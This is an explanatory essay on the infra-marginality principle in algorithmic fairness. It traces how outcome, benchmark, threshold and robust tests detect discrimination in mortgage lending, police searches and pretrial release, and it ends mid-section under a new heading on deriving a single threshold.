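# The Infra-Marginality Principle in Algorithmic Fairness, and Criteria That Correct Disparities in Society

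## What is the infra-marginality principle, and where does it come from?

The infra-marginality principle is a claim about when an algorithm, or an institution such as a bank or a police force, treats groups of people unfairly. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the principle that a system is "biased only if disparities in its behavior are worse than those ...". Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another repay their loans. A program that approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would show no bias by this principle, but one that approves 60% and 20% would. Foulds and colleagues described a measure that follows the principle as more politically conservative than the one they favored. They cited *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) for the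 principle, but that paper never states it. The paper is about infra-marginality, a flaw in a statistical test for discrimination.

The flaw and the principle are related all the same, and a few terms are needed to see how.

### Groups, scores and thresholds

A protected group is a group of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law or another rule restricts discrimination. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applicants from each of two such groups, A and B. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the bank wants to predict, here repaying a loan. If 60 of the 100 applicants in A would repay, A's base rate is 60%.

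The bank cannot know in advance who would repay, but it has a risk score for each applicant, which is the estimated probability of the outcome given what the bank knows about that person. The word "risk" is a little awkward in lending, where a high score means the applicant is likely to repay. It fits policing better, where the outcome is usually carrying contraband. The risk distribution, which Simoiu and colleagues call the signal distribution, is the spread of these scores within a group. Suppose 50 of A's applicants score 90% and the other 50 score 30%, while 20 of B's applicants score 80% and the other 80 score 30%. If the scores are accurate, 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay.

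The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. With a threshold of 50% for everybody, the bank lends to 50 people in A and 20 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Applicants who get a loan | 50% | 20% |
| Borrowers who repay | 90% | 80% |
| False negative rate: refusals among those who would have repaid | 25% | 60% |
| False positive rate: approvals among those who would default | 12.5% | 6.7% |

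Demographic parity requires that groups receive a decision at equal rates, and the bank violates it, with rates of 50% and 20%. Error-rate parity requires that groups have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or both. The bank violates every version of this requirement. Good applicants in B are more than twice as likely as good applicants in A to be denied a loan. Every row of the table shows a gap between the groups, even though the bank held all applicants to the same standard.

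### Two tests for discrimination

Economists faced this difficulty long before the work on algorithms, when they tested whether banks and police officers discriminate. The obvious method is the benchmark test, which compares how often each group receives a given decision. If a bank approves white applicants more often than minority applicants, it may be biased, or the minority applicants may be less creditworthy on average. In the second case, Simoiu and colleagues write, the gap may reflect reasonable business practice.

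An analyst could settle the matter by comparing applicants who are alike in every relevant respect, but lenders usually know things about applicants that analysts do not. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. Geoffrey Tootell, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, gave an example in 1993. If minority applicants tend to ask for larger loans relative to the value of the house, an analyst who has no record of that ratio will attribute its effect to race. Policing presents a more basic problem, because nobody has a list of the drivers on the road who might have been stopped. Simoiu and colleagues list substitutes that researchers have tried, including licensed drivers, drivers not at fault in two-vehicle crashes, and motorists stopped by aerial patrols.

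The Chicago economist Gary Becker proposed a way around these problems. Later writers trace the idea to his 1957 book on the economics of discrimination, and he applied it to bank loans in the published version of his Nobel address, Becker (1993), *Nobel Lecture*. Studies of mortgage lending at the time compared rejection rates for applicants with similar incomes and credit backgrounds, and typically concluded that banks rejected black applicants, though not Asian-American ones, more often than they should. Becker thought the studies should instead look at how the loans turned out. A bank that discriminates should earn greater profits on its loans to minority applicants than on its loans to white applicants, because it accepts barely profitable white applicants whom it would have rejected if they were black.

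The outcome test compares how often decisions about each group succeed. Success means repayment for a loan and finding contraband for a police search. The share of searches that find contraband is called the hit rate. If searches of minority drivers have a lower hit rate than searches of white drivers, officers would seem to be searching minority drivers on weaker suspicion.

The test is attractive because the analyst can judge the decisions by their results, without knowing what the lender or the officer knew. But Becker justifies it with an argument about marginally profitable applicants, those who barely qualify for a loan, while the test itself uses the profits on all the loans. Those profits are a guide to the profits on marginal applicants only if the groups have suitably similar risk distributions, which Becker does not discuss in his passage on lending.

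### Why the outcome test fails

Simoiu and colleagues use an imaginary population of drivers to show how the outcome test can fail. White drivers come in two types that officers can easily tell apart: some have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the others a 75% chance. Black drivers have either a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Officers ignore race and search anybody who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband, so they search all of the 75% and 50% drivers and nobody else. The hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. An analyst relying on the outcome test would wrongly conclude that officers set a lower bar for searching black drivers, when the bar was 10% for everyone.

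If the officers had been biased against white drivers, searching them at 5% suspicion and black drivers only at 45%, they would have searched the same people and found the same contraband. The same would be true if the two thresholds were reversed. The hit rates in this population are therefore compatible with no discrimination and with discrimination in either direction.

If R is a driver's risk score and t is the threshold, the search rate is the share of the group with R at or above t, and the hit rate is the average of R among those same people. That average depends on both t and how the scores above t are distributed, and the effect of the distribution can outweigh that of t. The result doesn't require a population with only two types of people. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) draw two smooth, overlapping risk distributions for loan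 applicants and apply a single threshold of 50% to both. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time, and borrowers in the other repay 64% of the time.

The problem takes its name from economics, where a marginal case is one that only just meets the threshold. "Infra-marginal" cases are some distance past it, or "away from the threshold", as Foulds and Pan put it in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*. To learn where a bank or an officer sets the threshold, one would have to look at people close to it. A hit rate or a repayment rate averages over everyone past the threshold, and in the example of the drivers, nobody is near the 10% threshold.

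### From mortgage lending to police searches

The objection predates the term "infra-marginality." Tootell's 1993 article replied to Becker, among others, in defense of a study of Boston mortgage lending that Tootell had written with three colleagues. He argued that a lender who cares only about profit should grant a mortgage whenever the probability of default is no higher than (m − s) / (m + d), where m is the mortgage rate, s is the return on a safe investment and d is the share of the loan lost in a default. With a mortgage rate of 8%, a safe return of 5% and a loss of 30%, the threshold is a default probability of about 8%, regardless of the applicant's race. But if the accepted minority applicants cluster near that threshold, while the accepted white applicants are spread more evenly across lower default probabilities, the minority borrowers will default more often on average. The applicants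 in the Boston data differed in this way, with a much larger proportion of the minority applications at the low end of creditworthiness.

Tootell's more basic complaint was that discrimination in lending happens to the people banks reject, who don't appear in records of defaults.

Others made the same argument that year, including the housing economist George Galster. As he later put it, if lenders are prejudiced, the marginal minority borrower will be better qualified than the marginal white borrower, but nothing follows about the average borrowers without arbitrary assumptions. The debate resumed when four economists reported that black borrowers with federally insured mortgages had higher default rates, and suggested that, under certain assumptions, this was evidence against discrimination. Brueckner (1996) reviewed the exchange in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination* and sided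 with the critics, though he added that the four had acknowledged many of the critics' points themselves. He explained that a prejudiced lender demands better qualifications from black applicants, which lowers their default rate, while disadvantages that are correlated with race and that the researchers could not observe, such as a weaker credit history, raise it. Black borrowers could therefore have a higher default rate whether or not the lender is prejudiced.

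The legal scholar Ian Ayres applied the argument to police searches and, according to Foulds and Pan, coined the term. *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres 2002) argues that a lower average success rate for searches of minorities does not necessarily prove that the threshold for searching them was lower. It also describes a second weakness of outcome tests, "subgroup validity". An observable sign may predict contraband among drivers of one race but not another, so an officer who tries to ignore race by applying the sign to everyone ends up with unequal hit rates. Ayres still thought outcome tests could supply credible evidence of racial profiling, especially alongside other evidence. Simoiu and colleagues instead tried to repair the method with a threshold test that estimates each group's risk distribution and threshold together.

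### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

All of these writers are looking for a double standard, which is only one meaning of discrimination. In Becker's theory of "tastes for discrimination," an employer dislikes a group and gives up profit to avoid hiring its members. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, and in the model of Simoiu and colleagues it appears as a different threshold for each group. Statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analyzed in the early 1970s, does not require dislike. The decision maker uses group membership as evidence about the individual. For example, an officer might search anyone who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband, but use the driver's race to estimate that likelihood. The officer applies the same threshold to everyone, but may still treat two drivers differently when they differ only in race.

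Simoiu and colleagues note that American officers may not lawfully use race in this way, except in narrow circumstances such as acting on a specific description of a suspect. However, their method does not test for such statistical discrimination. Like most empirical work on racial bias, it tests only for the taste-based kind. Ayres considered this a limitation of outcome tests generally, since they are poorly suited to detecting unequal treatment based on accurate statistical inference. Approval data do not help much either. In Brueckner's model, a lender who marks black applicants down out of prejudice makes the same decisions as one who does so based on a statistical prediction.

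Becker also noted that beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. If employers and teachers expect minority workers to be less productive, those workers have less reason to invest in education and training, which then makes them less productive. The risk distributions that a lender or employer takes as given may therefore partly result from discrimination by others.

### How the flaw became a principle

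In its older sense, infra-marginality is a warning that unequal averages do not establish unequal thresholds. This statistical argument does not assume that the differences between groups are fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extended the warning from human decisions to algorithms, arguing that the popular error rates also measure behavior away from the margin. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, also uses the older sense to explain why an employer with one hiring standard can end up with groups of employees who perform differently on average.

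Foulds and colleagues went further in a second formulation, describing the principle as the view that group differences in merit or risk "should be taken into account when determining whether bias has occurred". They argued that this view rests on the implicit assumption that society is a level playing field. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) grant that the term began as a technical point, but hold that both Ayres and Simoiu and colleagues "tacitly assume" the disparities are legitimate. They use the term for the conservative values they see behind it.

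This reading of Simoiu and colleagues is doubtful. One reason they suggest risk distributions might differ is that innocent minority drivers who expect discrimination may become nervous and evasive, and so be harder to tell from guilty ones. They are unlikely to presume that a difference with that origin is fair.

The term "infra-marginality" has also taken on other meanings. It originally named a flaw in a test, but *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) uses it for a kind of bias, in which a classifier gives different decisions to people with the same probability of the outcome. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the differences in data distributions between groups.

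Two standards are now called the infra-marginality principle, and the bank in the table above meets only one of them. The single-threshold standard requires a decision maker to apply the same risk threshold to every group. The no-amplification standard requires a system's disparities to be no larger than those in society, or in the data used to represent it.

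## How does the threshold test look for discrimination, and what has it found?

The single-threshold standard is hard to check because thresholds aren't recorded. A police department can report how many drivers of each race its officers searched and how often they found contraband, but not how suspicious an officer had to be before searching. Researchers have to infer that threshold, and the threshold test of Simoiu and colleagues is one way to do it. Two earlier methods were closer to the outcome test.

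In 2001 the economists John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd argued that the hit rate equals the threshold if drivers and officers respond to each other. In their model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of getting caught, and officers weigh the value of a find against the cost of a search. If one kind of driver carried contraband more often, officers would search those drivers more, and the drivers would carry less, until searching them was no more worthwhile than searching anyone else. As Gaebler and Goel put it, the risk distribution collapses to a single point. The average driver is then also the marginal driver, so Becker's test works. Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer objected that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

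In 2006, Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang compared officers of different races. They argued that if no officers are prejudiced, ranking drivers' races by either search rate or hit rate should give the same order for officers of every race. Their method does not assume that drivers are so well informed, but it misses any prejudice that officers of all races share.

### A model of a police search

Simoiu and colleagues model each stop in three steps. First, an officer stops a driver and sees the probability, p, that the driver has contraband. The model draws p at random from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a separate curve for each race in each department. Second, the officer searches the driver if p is at or above a threshold t, which is also specific to that race and department. Third, the search finds contraband with probability p.

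The mean, φ, and the total count, λ, determine the shape of a beta distribution. Here, φ is the share of stopped drivers who carry contraband. The total count is high when the drivers are similar in risk and low when their scores spread out toward 0 and 1, so a low λ means that officers can easily tell which drivers in the group carry contraband.

An officer may rely on things that researchers cannot see, such as a driver's nervousness. Researchers do not have to list these things, because p already reflects whatever the officer noticed. The model therefore avoids the omitted-variable bias that undermines benchmark tests.

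Thresholds are hard to infer from search rates and hit rates because different thresholds can produce the same rates. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical situations. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and they find contraband in 39% of searches of red drivers and 44% of searches of blue drivers. In the first situation, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so the officers discriminate against red drivers. In the second, it is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. An analyst using the benchmark and outcome tests would find bias against red drivers in both situations.

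The red group is almost the same in the two situations, but the blue group's average risk falls from about 39% to about 34%. Its total count also falls, from 26.5 to 6.2, so its scores are much more spread out. Officers can now recognize many low-risk blue drivers and avoid searching them, which keeps the search rate down. The blue drivers they do search include some very risky ones, which keeps the hit rate up. Simoiu and colleagues call this second situation "quite ordinary".

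### Three unknowns and two observations

The model has three unknowns (φ, λ and t) for each race in each department, but the records provide only a search rate and a hit rate. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Recording more stops would make those rates more precise but would not increase their number.

Simoiu and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that risk varies in an orderly way. They build each φ and each λ from one part that depends only on race (r) and another that depends only on the department (d):

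φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d)

λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The first equation therefore means that if the odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times as high for one race as for another in Raleigh, they are 1.5 times as high in every other department too. The thresholds can still vary freely. For R races and D departments, the risk distributions take 2(D + R − 1) parameters, or 206 in North Carolina instead of 800. Adding the 400 thresholds gives 606 unknowns, fewer than the 800 observations. The method depends on having more than two races to compare, because with two there would be 4D + 2 unknowns and only 4D observations, however many departments took part.

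The remaining information comes from hierarchical priors. A prior specifies which values of an unknown are plausible before seeing the data, and a hierarchical prior is partly learned from all the departments together. If one department stopped very few Asian drivers, the model pulls its estimate of the threshold applied to them toward the average for Asian drivers in other departments. The priors are fairly loose, allowing thresholds from about 2% to 98%, and broader priors did not change the main results.

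The estimated thresholds therefore depend on both the data and the assumptions. For example, the additive equations rule out the possibility that black drivers carry contraband more often than white drivers in some cities and less often in others. If they did, this variation might wrongly appear in the estimates as a difference in thresholds.

### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues obtained records of 9.5 million traffic stops that police in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014. They excluded the state patrol, whose officers made 47% of the stops but only 12% of the searches, and kept the 100 largest local departments, which left 4.5 million stops. Officers searched 4.1% of these drivers and found contraband in 29% of the searches.

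| Driver's race | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The thresholds are averages across departments, weighted by number of stops. Each credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right. By these estimates, officers required less than half as much suspicion to search black and Hispanic drivers as to search white drivers.

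Only the outcome test indicates bias against Asian drivers, because searches of them had a lower hit rate than searches of white drivers. Officers searched Asian drivers less often than white drivers, so the benchmark test shows no bias against them. The threshold test's inferred thresholds for the two groups are close enough that Simoiu and colleagues conclude there was no discrimination.

For black drivers, the results are less clear in individual departments than in the statewide averages. The benchmark and outcome tests both indicated bias against black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and against white drivers in one. The two tests conflicted in the other 42. The threshold test was more consistent, finding lower thresholds for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

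### The Raleigh police

The benchmark and outcome tests conflict in Raleigh, for example. Officers there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, so the benchmark test suggests bias against black drivers. But searches of black drivers found contraband 16% of the time, compared with 13% for white drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests that officers required stronger evidence before searching black drivers, and so were biased against white drivers.

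The threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which indicates bias against black drivers. In the fitted model, searches of black drivers still have a higher hit rate because the two groups' risk distributions have different shapes. The share of black drivers with a risk above 20% is four times the share of white drivers. Officers who apply the 6% threshold therefore search some black drivers whose risk is near the threshold, but also many whose risk is well above it, which raises the average hit rate.

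Nobody can observe the thresholds, but Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to trust their test. The best one uses information in the records that the model does not use. Stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search because the officer saw suspected contraband, and across the data such searches found contraband 52% of the time. One would expect this if black drivers were more often obviously likely to be carrying contraband.

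The other two reasons are weaker. All three tests indicate bias against Raleigh's Hispanic drivers, so the outcome test's result for black drivers is the exception. But how officers treat one group is limited evidence of how they treat another. Simoiu and colleagues also note that bias against white drivers would conflict with earlier research on traffic stops. That is a reason for suspicion, but it depends on Raleigh being similar to the places studied.

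### Checks on the North Carolina result

The fitted model reproduces the real search rates with a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, and the hit rates with one of 2.9 points. This is some support for the additive equations but much weaker support for the thresholds, because opposite thresholds can produce exactly the same rates, as in the example of the red and blue drivers.

Real officers are also less consistent than the model assumes. Simoiu and colleagues generated artificial stops in which the threshold varied at random, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points, and fitted the model again. The gap between the groups remained. Five points is large here, since lowering the threshold for black drivers by that much in every department would more than triple their search rate.

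A more serious possibility is that thresholds vary for a legitimate reason correlated with race. If officers search more readily at night, and stop more black drivers at night, black drivers will face a lower threshold on average even if officers ignore race. Simoiu and colleagues refitted the model separately by year, time of day, age and gender. The thresholds changed, but they were lower for black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in every subset.

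The law sets different standards for different searches. Officers need only "reasonable suspicion" to frisk a driver for weapons or to search somebody on probation, and they routinely search people after an arrest. Simoiu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only searches that required probable cause, a higher standard, and excluded those probably made because the driver was on probation. The thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. The gap remained, but the estimates changed a great deal, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentages.

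Simoiu and colleagues also ran two placebo tests, replacing the driver's race with the day of the week and then with the season. The model should find no discrimination in either case, and the thresholds came out nearly equal. However, drivers stopped on different days of the week are probably much alike, and any test for discrimination is harder to get right when the groups' risk distributions differ.

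The threshold test cannot rule out some explanations other than discrimination. The records do not show what an officer expected to find, and an officer might reasonably search on weaker suspicion for cocaine than for marijuana. If officers suspected black drivers of carrying cocaine more often, the test could indicate discrimination where there was none. The same could happen if officers searched more readily in heavily policed neighborhoods because searching there is less of a burden. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and note that the older tests have largely the same problems.

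Bias in the stops could distort the result in the other direction, because the model starts from drivers whom officers have already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) warn in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that racial bias may shape the stop records themselves, and that studies of what officers do next can then greatly underestimate discrimination. They were disputing a paper by Gaebler, Goel and others, which had found that such worries may be misplaced.

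### Faster tests and other uses

All these checks require fitting the model dozens of times, and a single fit could take hours. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) cut the time per fit to minutes by replacing the beta distribution with a "discriminant distribution". In this model, every pedestrian gives off a signal of how suspicious they are. The signals of people without weapons form a bell curve, and those of people with weapons form a bell curve of the same width, centered δ higher. An officer who sees the signal can work out the probability that the pedestrian has a weapon.

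Let φ be the share of people with weapons, x the signal at which an officer starts to search, and Q(x) the share of a standard bell curve that lies above x. Then:

search rate = (1 − φ) · Q(x) + φ · Q(x − δ)

hit rate = φ · Q(x − δ) / search rate

The first term of the search rate covers searches of people without weapons, and the second covers searches of people with them. A computer can evaluate these expressions much faster than the corresponding ones for beta distributions.

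Pierson and colleagues applied the method to decisions to frisk (pat down for a weapon) in 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2008 to 2012. Fitting the model took under a minute, compared with nearly two hours for the original version. Within the same precinct, the thresholds for black and Hispanic pedestrians were consistently lower than for white pedestrians. The thresholds had a 0.95 correlation with those from the original version, so the finding does not depend on using beta distributions. This is a fairly weak check, though, because discriminant distributions can approximate beta distributions moderately well.

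Pierson and colleagues also analyzed the earlier decision to stop somebody, which partly addresses the concern of Knox and colleagues. Nobody records the pedestrians whom officers do not stop, so they assumed that officers encounter a precinct's residents in proportion to their numbers in the census. From about 723,000 stops for suspected possession of a weapon, they inferred thresholds of roughly 6% for white pedestrians, 2% for Hispanic pedestrians and 1% for black pedestrians. The thresholds hardly changed when they halved or doubled the assumed share of white people on the street, because the hit rates, which do not depend on the census, were much higher for white pedestrians.

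In medical testing, being held to a higher threshold is a disadvantage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a larger share of tests came back positive among black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans, which suggested that doctors and clinics were testing black and Hispanic patients too little. Pierson (2020), in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*, pointed out that this comparison is an outcome test and is therefore subject to infra-marginality. She fitted a threshold model to county data from Indiana and found that black and Hispanic residents generally had to be likelier to have the disease than white residents before getting a test. Ethnicity was missing for about half of cases and tests in the median county, but the result held under three ways of processing the data.

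### Comparing people at the same risk

Some of the threshold test's inventors have also criticized it. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) object that the test's results depend partly on the priors and the form of the model, and that using it requires considerable statistical training. Goel co-authored both this paper and the one that introduced the test, and he and Gaebler have since repeated the first objection.

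Jung and colleagues prefer to estimate each person's risk directly, where the records are detailed enough. Putting every recorded variable into one regression to see whether race still matters can cause what Ayres named included-variable bias, the opposite of omitted-variable bias. For example, New York officers often recorded "furtive movements" as a reason for suspicion. These entries were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. If an analyst controls for them, the results understate the racial gap that risk does not justify.

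Risk-adjusted regression has three steps. The first is to estimate the probability that a frisk would find a weapon, using all the recorded information, including race. The second is to compare how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated risk, controlling for nothing else. The third is to estimate how much the result could change if officers had seen something important that the records leave out.

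Jung and colleagues tried this on 2.2 million of the New York stops. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. Controlling for all recorded variables reduced this ratio to about 1.2, whereas controlling for risk alone raised it to about 2. The increase makes sense because the stopped white pedestrians were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%) than the black (1.5%) or Hispanic (1.7%) pedestrians. Allowing for different practices by precinct and type of location left the ratio at about 2 for black pedestrians and lowered it to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians. A disparity remained even when they assumed that an unrecorded trait tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

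The method avoids infra-marginality because it compares people at the same risk. It also measures more than double standards, since it can show a disparity even when officers do not treat anyone differently by race. In a simulation where race played no part in the decision, Jung and colleagues still found risk-adjusted odds of 1.6 for black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers relied on signs that had little to do with risk.

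The New York data also raise a difficulty for the threshold test, which assumes that officers search everyone above a risk threshold and no one below it. Jung and colleagues estimated that officers frisked even the lowest-risk pedestrians more than 40% of the time, and higher-risk pedestrians only somewhat more often. Officers may have been reacting to things the forms do not record, but if they weren't, it is hard to say what threshold they were using.

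Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked black pedestrians more often. Which of the two groups fared worse overall therefore depends on how one averages over levels of risk. The main finding does not depend on the averaging, because black and Hispanic pedestrians both fared worse than white pedestrians at every level.

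### Looking only at the margin

Another approach is to find the marginal cases and compare their outcomes. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang did this in 2018 for judges' pretrial release decisions. Some judges are more lenient than others, and if cases reach them roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The marginal defendants are then the additional ones whom a slightly more lenient judge releases. Researchers can measure how many of them miss court or commit a crime without estimating a whole risk distribution.

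Marginal white defendants had higher rates of misconduct than marginal black defendants. Judges were therefore accepting more risk when they released white defendants, which Arnold, Dobbie and Yang took as evidence of bias against black defendants.

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, ask whether the outcomes of marginal cases would reveal bias even if researchers knew them perfectly. Judges may care about more than misconduct. Suppose a judge wants to keep people from losing their jobs, so she releases employed defendants with a misconduct risk of up to 30% but unemployed defendants only up to 20%, and ignores race. If her marginal white defendants mostly have jobs and her marginal black defendants mostly do not, those white defendants will commit more misconduct. The test will then indicate bias against black defendants,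 even though she would treat black and white defendants with the same employment status and risk alike.

Canay and colleagues show that the outcome test can miss real bias, report bias that isn't there, or get the direction of bias wrong whenever considerations hidden from the researcher affect a judge's cutoff, even if those considerations are unrelated to race. The test is valid if nothing hidden from the researcher affects a judge's cutoff, though the defendant's race may. That condition is demanding, and the threshold test makes a similar assumption by giving each race in each department a single threshold.

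*Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2020) replies that its critics define bias too narrowly. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang count a judge as biased if accurate predictions of misconduct cannot explain why she treats black and white defendants differently at the margin. For example, a judge who dislikes black people might set a stricter standard for a zip code where almost all defendants are black than for one where almost all are white, even though zip code does not predict risk. She treats black and white defendants from the same zip code identically, so she is unbiased by the critics' definition.

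The example is persuasive, but by the same definition, the judge who worries about jobs is biased too, although she has no ill will toward anyone. Arnold and colleagues accept this kind of consequence, and say that their measure covers unequal treatment for any reason unrelated to the true risk of misconduct. They also concede that the published version of their 2018 paper defined bias by comparing defendants with the same other characteristics, and that they clarified this later in an appendix, so Canay and colleagues had good reason to read it as they did. Canay and colleagues kept their criticism in a 2022 revision of their paper, which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024.

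Much of the disagreement is about what to call the finding. Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, also defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination, and shows that marginal outcomes can reveal it. They can be used to reject the claim that a judge ranks defendants by an accurate prediction of the outcome she is legally required to consider. Data on misconduct cannot be used to decide whether she should be allowed to consider anything else, such as a defendant's job.

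### Combining the benchmark and outcome tests

Tests at the margin need something close to random assignment, and risk-adjusted regression needs detailed records. Gaebler and Goel (2025) offer a robust outcome test that needs only decision rates and outcome rates, which police departments and banks commonly report. In lending, the test finds discrimination if one group gets loans less often than another and its borrowers repay more often. In police searches, it finds discrimination if officers search one group more often than another and find contraband less often. If the benchmark and outcome tests conflict, the result is inconclusive.

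Each test can fail, but they cannot both fail in the same direction if the two groups' risk distributions, f₁(r) and f₀(r), satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This property holds if the ratio f₁(r)/f₀(r) only rises, or only falls, as risk r goes from 0 to 1. If all the applicants were lined up from lowest to highest risk, the first group's share would then only rise, or only fall, along the line.

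When the property holds, the group with the lower base rate has lower scores throughout. At any shared threshold, a smaller share of its members qualify, and those who qualify repay less often on average. Gaebler and Goel's proof applies these two facts to cases such as a bank that lends to group B less often than to group A, where B's borrowers repay more often.

- If B has the higher base rate, a shared threshold would give B at least as many loans per applicant as A. B gets fewer, so its threshold must be higher.
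- If B has the lower base rate, a shared threshold would give B a repayment rate no higher than A's. B's is higher, so again its threshold must be higher.

The analyst doesn't have to know which case applies, because the conclusion is the same in both.

Without the property, the robust test is no longer guaranteed to be correct. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a bank applies a threshold of 50% to everyone and lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other. The first group's borrowers repay 62% of the time and the second group's 67%. The test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group. That group's scores are more spread out, so a smaller share of its members pass the threshold, but those who do are more likely to repay on average.

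The example of red and blue drivers from Simoiu and colleagues is an even worse case. In their first situation, the ratio of the two curves moves in one direction, and the robust test correctly finds bias against red drivers. In the second, the ratio rises and then falls. The benchmark and outcome tests both still indicate bias against red drivers, but the officers are using a lower threshold for blue drivers. Goel's later robust test therefore gets the direction of bias wrong in a situation that he and his co-authors had called ordinary.

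The robust test's value therefore depends on how often groups differ in this way. Gaebler and Goel expect the property to approximately hold when risk is about equally hard to judge in each group. They checked it using data on online loan applicants, defendants awaiting trial, pedestrians stopped by police and law school applicants. In all four datasets, the ratio moved mostly in one direction, though never perfectly. They then simulated decisions with many pairs of thresholds. When the robust test gave a result, it almost always got the direction of discrimination right, while the ordinary outcome test was often wrong. These results are encouraging, but Gaebler and Goel had to estimate the risks from incomplete information. For example, they could see whether a loan was repaid only if the lender had granted it. An officer may also find one group harder to judge for reasons the data don't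 record, such as nervousness.

The robust test is inconclusive more often when base rates are far apart. The group with the higher base rate then tends to have both the higher decision rate and the higher success rate, even if there is some discrimination. In the simulations of law school admissions, where the gaps were especially large, the test was inconclusive in many cases where there was discrimination.

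In the North Carolina data, the robust test would find discrimination against black and Hispanic drivers statewide, and would be inconclusive for Asian drivers. It would also be inconclusive for black drivers in Raleigh, where the threshold test's answer depends on its assumptions. It would find bias against black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments, the ones where the two older tests agreed.

Gaebler and Goel ran the test on 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and nearly all the remaining results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated bias against white people, relative to black people, in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel could not check the likelihood ratio property in these data, because officers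 recorded many details only when they carried out a search. They relied instead on their earlier check, which found that the property held approximately for pedestrians. But that check covered a different population, in which the stopped white people probably had the higher base rate, while in California they probably had the lower one.

A positive result does not establish prejudice either. Gaebler and Goel measure thresholds against the true risk given what the decision maker knew, so a bank that innocently underestimates one group's ability to repay counts as applying a double standard. Their test therefore covers more than taste-based discrimination. Its result can be yes, no or inconclusive, and it does not measure how large the difference in thresholds is.

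Their theorem also covers decision makers without a sharp threshold, whose chance of acting rises gradually with risk, which helps with officers like those in New York. But it still requires them to respond to risk in a similar way for both groups, and the crossing curves for black and Hispanic pedestrians suggest that officers do not always do so.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of academic peer review, tries to measure how far its data are from breaking the condition. It compares the variance of reviewers' scores within each group and sets how unequal those variances would have to be before the verdict could change. For institutional prestige, the ratio of the variances was 1.01, and the verdict could change at 15.1. For gender, the figures were 0.99 and 9.4. Similar variances make a violation less likely but do not rule it out. The study describes its index as stylized and says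 it does not follow from the theorem.

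## Why apply one threshold to everyone?

Researchers have to infer a police officer's threshold, but the designer of an algorithm chooses the threshold and can look it up. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) built on this difference in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, noting that popular fairness criteria required algorithms to equalize infra-marginal statistics such as detention rates and error rates, "even though the thresholds themselves are directly observable". Three of the five authors had also worked on threshold tests for policing.

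Corbett-Davies and colleagues needed an argument about costs and benefits to explain why a single threshold would be the right policy, since seeing the thresholds doesn't explain it.

### Deriving the threshold

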